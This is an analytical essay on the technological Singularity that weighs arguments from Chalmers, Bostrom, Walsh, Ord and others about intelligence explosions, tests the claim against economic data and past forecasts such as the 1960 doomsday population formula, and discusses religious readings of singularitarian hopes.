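The exponential curve doubles about every seven years. The hyperbolic curve takes five years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years.

Kurzweil relies on exponential curves, so the Singularity he predicts is not a mathematical one. Walsh raises the same quibble about many other proponents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that people now use the word for any rapid takeoff of AI, whether or not growth becomes infinite. The paper also calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before the date when it would become infinite.

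In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) points out that some curves grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity. One example is dA/dt = A log A. If A starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this equation to one that reaches infinity, because he could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

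### The speed explosion

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published an argument that does lead to infinite speed. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the engineering. Their first doubling takes two years. They now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed becomes infinite after four years. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supposes that each new machine is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, so intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years.

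The sum is correct, but no machine could keep to the schedule. The eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours, the twenty-first a minute, and the fifty-first only the time light takes to travel 17 metres. Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics would stop the process, and that a finite supply of energy would stop it even without them. Practical limits would probably come much earlier. Even an engineer who thought a thousand times faster would have to wait for a factory to make the chips. Ord notes that each improvement in chips has needed more labour and capital than the one before, and that there is a limit to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of them.

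Ord generalises the point to any process in which AI systems improve their successors. Capability can become infinite only if the time per cycle shrinks so quickly that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1, ½, ¼ and so on meet that condition, but cycles of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, even one second, capability cannot become infinite, although it can still grow faster than exponentially. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for its own models, in which any fixed delay in putting improvements to use prevents infinite capability.

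A believer can cut the series short, giving up the infinity, and keep nearly everything that made the argument alarming. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and a little under four years have passed.

### A trilemma for singularitarians

In *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2023), the philosopher Chen starts from the singularitarian's two claims, the forecast and the call to act. Both depend on the concept of a Singularity. Chen argues that this concept has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense, and that each option is a problem for the singularitarian.

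Taken literally, the Singularity is a point where something becomes infinite, and Chen thinks such points probably exist only in equations. He gives the example of water spiralling down a drain. Its speed is roughly c/r, where c is a constant and r is the distance from the centre. The formula gives an infinite speed at the centre, which real water can't reach.

He is right about this, but hardly anyone disagrees. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model predicts an infinity at some date, it must fail somewhere before then, but it may still be accurate over a large range of capabilities. Similarly, the drain formula breaks down at the centre but correctly describes a real whirlpool that spins faster further in.

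Chen anticipates a reply of this kind from Chalmers, who thinks that speed and intelligence might go far beyond human levels without becoming infinite. Chen answers that without the infinity, the Singularity is a metaphor for some technological change that radically alters civilisation before mid-century.

He objects that the data underdetermine the metaphor, meaning that they fit a rival hypothesis equally well. The exponential trends in computing that believers cite look much like the early part of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off. Suppose the exponential curve in the example above had a ceiling at 1,000. In year 10 it would stand at 2.71 instead of 2.72, a gap too small for most real data to reveal. By year 100 it would have flattened out near 957, while the original curve would have passed 22,000.

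That is a good reason not to extend a trend for decades. However, it concerns the evidence for the claim, and data can underdetermine a claim only if the claim is clear enough to have consequences. Growth that follows an S-curve can also level off at any height. If machine capability levels off at a thousand times its present value, human life will still have changed enormously.

Chen goes further and says that a natural law favours the S-curve, but he protects this law from refutation. When later data contradict an S-curve that once fitted well, he suggests blaming the software, the forecaster's choices or the quality of the data. A singularitarian who defended exponential growth this way would be open to the charge of pseudoscience that Chen makes under his final option.

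Under that option, the word means nothing, so claims that contain it could never turn out false, and Chen recommends abandoning the concept. He offers little argument that it is meaningless, beyond noting that it has no agreed definition and is often defined by other obscure terms.

The trilemma leaves out a plain reading: "Machines will be far beyond human level within years." Every word here has its ordinary meaning, and nothing has to become infinite. A doctor can likewise predict that a fever will be far above normal within hours. The phrase has borderline cases, but a forecaster can make it more precise by choosing a test and a date. Chen's argument does work against people who switch between meanings. Kurzweil, for example, says that growth rates will stay finite, but the curve that best fits his chart "Countdown to Singularity" is hyperbolic and becomes infinite in 2029.

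### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers himself uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A machine is AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

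1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together, the premises imply that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a lack of resources or a decision to stop.

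The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but nobody has a scale for measuring the difference in intelligence between a mouse and Einstein.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. The second premise assumes that people will build a human-level machine using a method they can improve, as they usually can with programs and learning algorithms. Emulating a brain is not such a method, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

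The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, no machine will ever be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. The argument is logically valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

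As one reason for optimism, Chalmers argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is small on this scale, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing drew on decades of work in logic and the average human was not trying to design one. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom successfully defends it.

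In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers repeats a parody that a teacher at Berkeley gave him. A superteacher could teach even better teachers, who could teach better ones still, causing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that proportionality fails for teaching because pupils' brains have limited capacity. He admits that his own argument may depend largely on whether proportionality holds for machines, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined this.

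Hanson, one of the commentators, objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since human intelligence was already rising. IQ scores go up by about three points a decade. Chalmers answered that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, enough to take people to AI+ but not to AI++.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument without relying on intelligence. His version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Science might qualify as the second ability, but happiness probably would not. Machines might become extremely good at programming without getting much better at making peace, and this version makes clear what evidence would reveal that.

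The argument is clear, but its prediction is hard to prove wrong. Nobody alive today will live to see the "within centuries" deadline missed. The defeaters also include the possibility that AI+ systems decline to build their successors, so if AI+ arrived and nothing followed, a defender could always say that the systems had declined.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* approaches the question of speed with an equation. As the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives it:

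rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls a takeoff from human level to superintelligence slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

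The equation is compatible with any of these. Suppose the system does the research itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, it becomes dI/dt = kI², and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. If recalcitrance is proportional to I, intelligence grows linearly. A forecaster would need to measure how optimisation power and recalcitrance change as intelligence grows before using the equation to make a prediction.

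Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise enormously as a project succeeds, first because people invest in it and then because the system helps to improve itself. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak because the main grounds for expecting low recalcitrance, such as spare hardware that better software could use, were one-off gains that developers had probably already used up.

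Economists have since given the two quantities more exact counterparts. In the equation that Li and colleagues start from, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, progress explodes only if λ/β is greater than 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines an explosion as a sustained rise in technology's growth rate, caused by AI progress while the other inputs stay fixed. This definition excludes brief spurts and doesn't require growth to become infinite.

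### Walsh's objections and the replies

Walsh's six objections are mostly about recalcitrance, though he does not use the term. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017) answers them one by one. Yampolskiy had made similar objections two years earlier, but he thinks a Singularity is more likely than Walsh does.

Walsh first argues that faster chips will not by themselves produce intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years to learn might play a decent game, but concedes that this is speculation until someone simulates a dog. Walsh's objection works against arguments that rely on hardware alone. It is weaker once machines can do research at a human level, because a team that thinks a thousand times faster gets much more done, even if its members are no cleverer.

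Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, when the history of science suggests that humans are not special. Yampolskiy answers that a human with unlimited paper can compute whatever a universal computer can. But every laptop is a universal computer in this sense, and laptops do not redesign themselves. Good's argument suggests a better answer, which is that the human level matters because humans design today's machines. Walsh replies that this assumes humans are intelligent enough to build a better designer.

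Walsh counts the distinction between doing a task and improving one's ability to do it among his strongest points. His example is that by 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but deep learning had not improved itself, and people had worked hard for every advance in its algorithms. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at everything, including AI research, but this definition does not show that anyone can build one. He also concedes that Walsh's objection is probably the best of the six. Walsh's example is now dated, however, as Ord lists early cases of AI contributing to AI research, such as a more efficient method for multiplying matrices and code for new AI systems.

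Yampolskiy replies to the objection about diminishing returns that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …. This is true, but the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10, which would take over a thousand years if each cycle of improvement took a month. Ord's analysis separates the size of each gain from the time it takes. Even gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on would produce an explosion if the cycles got shorter fast enough.

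The last two objections concern limits. Walsh thinks that intelligence may have a ceiling and sees little reason to think the ceiling is far above human level. Chalmers thinks evolution is unlikely to have reached that ceiling with humans. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a human. Walsh adds that no amount of intelligence can solve undecidable problems, for which no general method exists. Yampolskiy rightly answers that a superintelligence does not have to solve them. Humans cannot solve them either, so they have no bearing on whether a machine could become far more intelligent than humans.

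### The event-horizon puzzle

If nobody can foresee anything beyond the Singularity, as Vinge's version holds, then nobody can predict that machines will end ageing, as enthusiasts do, or kill everyone, as pessimists do. Vinge's own forecast that the human era would end is also a claim about what lies beyond. Eden explains that the metaphor combines two parts of a black hole, the singularity at the centre, where quantities such as density become infinite or meaningless, and the event horizon some distance out, which blocks the view from outside. A change in history could have either feature without the other.

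The puzzle disappears if only some things beyond the horizon are unpredictable. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will win, because the weak player knows that the grandmaster wants to win. Chalmers, like Bostrom in 1998, thinks that a superintelligence's values may largely determine what happens, and adds that machines copied from human brains would probably have roughly human values. So anyone who forecasts paradise or ruin also has to say what the machines will want and why. A forecaster who cannot do that can still predict superintelligence, but has no basis for saying whether it will be good or bad.

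### A testable version

A testable version of the claim needs a measure that does not depend on a theory of intelligence. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers admits that his argument would fail on some scales. Eden argues that IQ scores would mean nothing for a superintelligence. Measuring tasks and the time they take avoids most of these difficulties, because an hour is the same length for any mind. The claim then divides into six statements. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and each forecaster must supply the date D (Kurzweil's would be 2029 for the first statement).

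| Statement | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| By date D, one AI system does nearly all kinds of desk work as well as a typical professional. | D passes, and independent tests still find common kinds of desk work that no system can do. |
| When AI does most AI research, progress keeps speeding up without extra people or chips. | Each new generation of AI brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, or takes longer to arrive. |
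| Within ten years of surpassing the best human AI researchers, AI does in a day what the best human teams in most sciences do in a year. | Ten years pass without this, and no disaster or decision to stop has intervened. |
| Gains in AI research carry over to other fields. | AI research speeds up greatly, but medicine and engineering advance at their old pace. |
| Superintelligence breaks with earlier history, so that the world economy doubles in two years or less. | Superintelligence has existed for ten years, and the economy still takes decades to double. |
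| After that break, even good forecasters do no better than chance on questions about the next five years. | Their predictions remain clearly better than chance. |

None of the statements in the table requires an infinity, and a person can accept some and reject others. Walsh expects the first to come true and doubts the second. Chaisson could accept the first four and still deny that the change is a break on a cosmic scale. Most are conditional on an earlier statement, so if human-level AI never arrives, the first will fail and the others will remain untested.

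Observers may find the second statement difficult to check in time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell an explosion from steady growth. This observer knows the initial rate of progress and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it arrives. Suppose each improvement raises capability by 10 per cent. With the researchers' illustrative values, their formula gives roughly 29 improvements for an error rate of 5 per cent, by which point capability has grown about sixteenfold. The explosion in this example takes 17 months on average, and in about month 11 the observer becomes confident that it is happening. Real observers, who see only some of the improvements and must estimate the rest, would need longer.

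## How have the forecasts fared so far?

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The most precise forecast of a singularity is about human population, not machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026 that day is still a few weeks away, but the forecast failed long ago. Its failure is unusually easy to study, because the paper gives a mechanism, a formula and a margin of error, and statisticians publish a new population figure every year.

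Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, and this assumption works well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster thought humans might be different because they communicate. Creatures that can form coalitions act less like rivals and more like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population may keep its members alive better. The growth rate then rises with the number of people, which produces hyperbolic growth.

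To test the idea, the team collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them to this formula, where t is the year:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 per cent. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The stated margin of five and a half years either way allowed any date from 2021 to 2032. Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population estimates of the time. But they pointed out that the formula, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

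The table compares the formula with World Bank figures from *Population, Total for World* and *Population Growth for World* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The formula gives a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | no figure |
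| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

For more than thirty years, the formula's population totals looked accurate. The real population was slightly higher than predicted until 1994, when the prediction overtook it. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the change at about 1993. One month before the predicted doomsday, the formula gives about two trillion people, while the real number is around 8.3 billion.

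The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rates. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1963 and has stayed below the formula's rate since 1975. Someone who compared only the totals would have trusted the formula for almost twenty more years, and many people did. According to SciTechDaily, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value, and a chemical industry witness used it before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963. With technology too, a total can match an explosive curve for years after the acceleration has stopped, so it is safer to check whether the growth rate is still rising.

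### Why the population curve failed

In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Nobody in 1960 could have known that growth was about to peak. But the economic demographer Dean Spears told the magazine that there had never been any reason to expect growth to keep accelerating, because it came from more children surviving rather than from people having ever more of them. Sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs had reduced child deaths. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them.

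Cohen and Spears are both right, but about different things. Nobody in 1960 could have known the date of the peak, but people could have known that falling death rates would not drive growth forever. In letters to *Science* at the time, critics called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The curve summarised 2,000 years of data well, but the data contained no information about what would happen when nearly all children survived.

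The paper was also a warning, and its subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growth continuing as it had for two millennia. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. He wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

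The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, but the evidence that the warning caused the fall is poor. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen even without China's one-child policy or India's forced sterilisations. Popular Science attributes much of the decline to education and paid work for women, contraception and the move to cities, where an extra child is less useful than on a farm. Human choices did prevent this singularity, but most were couples' decisions about their own families.

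### Later fits to population and output

*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) argues that the hyperbolic curve still best describes the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution, although critics called it suspiciously simple and found exponents as low as 0.7 in later data. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Yakovenko fitted figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found slower patterns of growth for most of that time, with hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000. He attributes the change around 1700 to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, four years later than the original.

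The predicted date hardly moved when Yakovenko added more than sixty years of data and allowed for a completely different early history. This stability doesn't confirm the forecast, because the population had already stopped following the hyperbolic curve. It shows only that two hyperbolas fitted to overlapping data resemble each other.

Yakovenko checks this using the inverse of the population, 1 divided by N. If growth is hyperbolic, the inverse falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. Instead, its fall has slowed while it is still well above zero. With N in billions, World Bank figures show that it fell by 0.106 between 1960 and 1980, 0.063 between 1980 and 2000, and 0.035 between 2000 and 2020.

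Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. His new curve fits past population closely, as von Foerster's did, but the forecast already looks wrong. The World Bank's figure for 2025 is 8.22 billion, about 75 million more than the year before, so the population has probably passed his maximum about four years early.

Economic output gives a similar result. Estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973 were not published until 2001. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), von Foerster's team could have used them to predict an "economic doomsday" on Saturday 23 July 2005, when world output would become infinite, but this did not happen.

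These failures count against the argument that a smooth accelerating curve is enough to predict when a break in history will come. Von Foerster had two millennia of data and a plausible feedback loop, but the loop stopped working within a few years of publication. The failures do not refute Good's intelligence explosion, which has a different mechanism.

### Dates for thinking machines

Many forecasts about intelligent machines have dates. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* lists several by leading AI researchers. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would beat the world chess champion and psychology would be largely computerised. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said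 in 1970 that a machine with human-level intelligence was three to eight years away.

| Forecast | Date given | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon (1957): a computer beats the world chess champion | 1967 | happened in 1997 |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | missed |
| Good (1965): someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | more likely than not by 2000 | missed |
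| Minsky (1970): a machine has human-level intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | missed |
| Vinge (1993): people have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, and a surprise if the event came after 2030 | first date missed, later one still open |
| Kurzweil (2005): a thousand dollars buys the computing power of a brain | 2020 | probably missed |
| Kurzweil (2005): a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | not yet due |
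| Kurzweil (2005): the Singularity | 2045 | not yet due |

Every date in the table that has passed was too early, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates, especially ones in the near future. But the forecasts were not equally bad. Good said only "more likely than not", and someone who gives events a 60 per cent chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence of poor judgment. Simon and Minsky's misses are harder to excuse because they expressed far more confidence.

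A predicted event can still happen after its forecast date. A computer did beat the world chess champion, thirty years late, but in an unexpected way. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, told Popular Science that fifty years earlier people would have imagined a chess champion as a general mind that could also write poetry. The computer that won, Deep Blue, could only play chess. Naam concluded that engineers were only building better specialised systems and that AI was not heading towards general intelligence.

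That was a reasonable description of Deep Blue and of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It has proved a poor guide to where the field was heading, since a single language model can now write a poem, explain a medical paper and correct a computer program. Sceptics have made forecasts too, and a fair account has to judge them by the same standard.

Walsh explains the early optimism by diminishing returns, since anyone who extrapolates from quick early gains will set the date too soon. He also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. This explains why Simon and Minsky's forecasts missed, but not how long the delay will last, so it can't be used to judge whether a forecast for 2029 or 2045 is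 too early.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh also quotes, argues more broadly that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it will come, since the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood never arrived. His point holds against anyone whose only evidence is a vivid picture. But a list of failures is little help in estimating the odds unless someone also counts the predictions that came true, such as the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

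### Scoring Vinge and Kurzweil

Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. No superhuman intelligence had appeared, and humans were still running their own affairs. Popular Science described his position as 2023, "or 2030 at the absolute latest", but he wrote only that he would be surprised by a date after 2030, which doesn't rule one out. His central claim is also hard to score because he predicted that people would have the *means* to create superhuman intelligence, and they could have the means for years without knowing how to use them.

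He had said that a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign of failure, and the evidence mostly suggests that this did not happen. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist Nordhaus (2017) calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. Individual chips may have improved more slowly in the last decade of that period, but for many uses better software and many processors working together appear to have made up for it. According to Walsh, the number of computations per joule of energy has also doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s.

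These figures also support Kurzweil's claim that computing power per dollar roughly doubles each year, at least up to 2014. His prediction that by 2020 a thousand dollars would buy one brain's worth of computing, or 10¹⁶ calculations per second, seems to have been less accurate. Nordhaus reports that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 performed 9.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, or about nine brains' worth. On Kurzweil's schedule, one brain's worth would have cost about $16,000 in 2016, four doublings before 2020, and the supercomputer about $150,000. Machines of that class cost many millions. The comparison is rough, because a supercomputer is not the cheapest way to buy calculations and people count them differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that computing fell behind his schedule.

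Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Nordhaus cites a figure of about 10¹⁸ computations per second, a hundred times Kurzweil's. This difference matters little if computing power doubles every year, since a hundredfold increase then takes less than seven years. The growth rate matters far more. If each doubling took two years, a millionfold increase would take about forty years instead of twenty. Such dates are easy to get wrong. Nordhaus wrote that supercomputer speeds growing at 82 per cent a year would reach 10¹⁸ computations per second by 2017, but his figures give 2020.

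The hardware curve is the best-supported part of Kurzweil's forecast, but it proves little about intelligence. Walsh argued this with the example of a dog that thinks faster without becoming more intelligent. The most important question before 2029 is whether anyone builds AGI, and the price of computation can't answer it.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Simon expected computers to be able to do anything a man can do, yet he thought productivity would go on rising without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus disagrees. He argues that if computers could do everything people can, productivity would very likely accelerate a great deal. An approaching Singularity should then be visible in economic statistics, so Nordhaus looked for signs of it. He published a first version of his study in 2015, a revision in 2017 and a journal version in 2021.

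He defines a Singularity as a point after which economic growth rises sharply, as improvements in information technology spread through the rest of the economy. Cheap computing isn't enough to cause this. Consumers may love their phones, he writes, but they cannot eat the electronic output, and factories need labour, energy and materials as well as information. A Singularity therefore depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

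Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people increase their use of information relative to other goods when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose people spend half their money on information and half on handicrafts, and information then becomes a thousand times cheaper relative to handicrafts. With an elasticity of 0.5, information's share of spending falls to about 3 per cent. People buy more information, but it costs so little that nearly all their money goes on handicrafts, and the economy can grow only about as fast as handicrafts improve. With an elasticity of 1.25, information's share rises to about 85 per cent, and its rapid progress drives most of the economy's growth.

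Nordhaus checked this for American consumers, using spending and prices in 89 categories since 1929. Over the whole period, spending tended to fall in the categories whose prices fell fastest, which points to an elasticity below 1. On this evidence, progress in computing contributes less and less to growth in consumption as computing gets cheaper. But he acknowledges that an average across categories could miss a single sector with rapidly falling prices, which would be enough for a singularity if it took over all spending.

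Nordhaus argues that high elasticity among consumers could only make growth fast, and that growth without limit requires information to replace other inputs in production. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labour stays fixed, technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates because production gradually shifts towards the input that is improving, even though the rate of innovation never changes and no machine has to redesign itself.

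The model implies changes that economists can look for. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on a forum of the effective altruism movement, summarises six of them:

| What to measure | What an approaching Singularity would bring | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | it speeds up | it is slowing |
| Share of income going to owners of capital | it approaches 100% | it is rising by about 0.5% a year, so about a century to go |
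| Price of capital goods | they become very cheap | outside computing, prices are falling slowly |
| Capital compared with output | the stock grows large | it is slowly shrinking |
| Information technology as a share of capital | it becomes dominant | it is rising, but needs more than a century |
| Wage growth | it speeds up | it is slowing |

Readers have counted the results differently. Hanson, working from the 2015 version, found that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. A participant in the forum discussion counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a Singularity more than a hundred years away. Nordhaus concluded in each version that the Singularity is not near.

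The productivity results are the strongest evidence against Kurzweil's belief that a general acceleration was already under way. A Singularity should make the economy more productive whatever its cause, but for decades productivity growth slowed while computers improved enormously. The wage test is weaker because it depends on the details of the model. Wages rise in Nordhaus's version because human labour remains scarce and useful. If machines could replace workers completely, no employer would pay a worker more than the cost of the machine, and wages might fall during an explosion.

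The two estimates of a century assume that shares of income and capital will keep changing at their recent pace, so they cannot rule out the sudden change that believers expect. Suppose a new kind of AI accounts for a thousandth of the economy and doubles its share every year. Its share would be only about 3 per cent after five years, which is easy to overlook in national statistics, but more than half after nine. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that no economic Singularity was in progress when he made them, but they are less useful as an early warning. All three versions appeared before ChatGPT.

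### Could machines restart the loop?

Participants in the forum discussion compared Nordhaus's tests with a projection by David Roodman, who extrapolated the long-run acceleration of growth like von Foerster but allowed for random variation. One participant thought Nordhaus relied on too little data, from too short a period, and on too many assumptions about how technology works. He or she still expected Roodman's dates to be at least 20 to 40 years too early, because the world had gone through about forty years of relative stagnation and slow periods tend to last. Judging by economic history alone, the participant put the chance of a Singularity before 2100 at probably less than half.

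The second reason for caution in that comment, which recalls von Foerster, is that past acceleration may have come from population growth. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food and better medicine, and these support more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that this loop was heading for a singularity until population growth slowed in the 1960s and "cancelled" it. People kept getting richer, but they stopped turning their wealth into more children, and therefore more researchers.

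Nordhaus discusses a simple equation from growth theory that shows why the number of people matters. Assume that the amount of new knowledge produced each year is proportional to economic output raised to some power b, and that output is knowledge multiplied by labour. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to:

labour^b × knowledge^(b − 1)

If b is 1.5, the growth rate doubles every time knowledge quadruples, even with the same number of workers, and progress explodes. If b is 0.5, the growth rate halves because new ideas become harder to find, and only adding workers can sustain it. Nordhaus writes that economists have not taken the explosive case seriously because it leaves out diminishing returns and because productivity growth has not accelerated in recent years.

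Alexander thinks AI might revive the loop, because it could turn money into researchers without anyone raising and educating a child. If companies could copy AI researchers, these would replace labour in the equation, and their numbers could grow with the economy again. Progress might then accelerate even if ideas kept getting harder to find. This is the strongest reason to think that the failure of von Foerster's curve does not rule out a singularity driven by machines.

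The loop still works only if every step in it does. The 1960 forecast wrongly assumed that a richer and better-informed population would go on growing faster. With AI, the loop could fail because of the supply of chips and electricity, the time that experiments take, or the difficulty of the remaining problems. The population figures and Nordhaus's statistics come from a period when humans did nearly all the research, so they cannot show whether progress would keep speeding up once machines did that work.

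## In what ways does it resemble a religion?

Historians and scholars of religion have mostly studied the story believers tell about the growth curves, not the curves themselves. Many find old Christian hopes in that story, though they disagree about whether that makes it a religion.

### Technology as a means of salvation

In *The Religion of Technology*, written in the 1990s, the historian David Noble argued that Western inventors had for about a thousand years treated technology as a way to recover what humanity lost in the Garden of Eden. Early Christian thinkers had mostly regarded the crafts as useful in a fallen world but irrelevant to the soul. Noble dates the change to the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena described the mechanical arts as part of humanity's original likeness to God, so that practising them could help restore that likeness. Noble traced the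 idea from medieval monasteries to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI.

The religious motive is easy to document for some of these people. Francis Bacon ended his *Novum Organum* (1620) with the hope that the arts and sciences could partly repair humanity's loss of dominion over nature in the Fall. In *Technological Singularity*, the Czech cyberculture researcher Mareš (2026) follows Noble in arguing that Silicon Valley turned this old tradition into a secular quasi-religion with its own prophets and dogmas. But the motive is harder to document for people who don't believe in Eden, and the link between medieval monks and atheist programmers is mostly inferred from how similar their hopes are.

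In *Virtual Immortality* (2021), the German scholar of religion Oliver Krüger also traced the hope of living on inside machines to the Enlightenment's faith in progress, to theories of evolution, and to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought the universe was evolving towards a final union of minds in God, the "Omega Point". Krüger noted many parallels between these ideas and religion but did not call them a religion.

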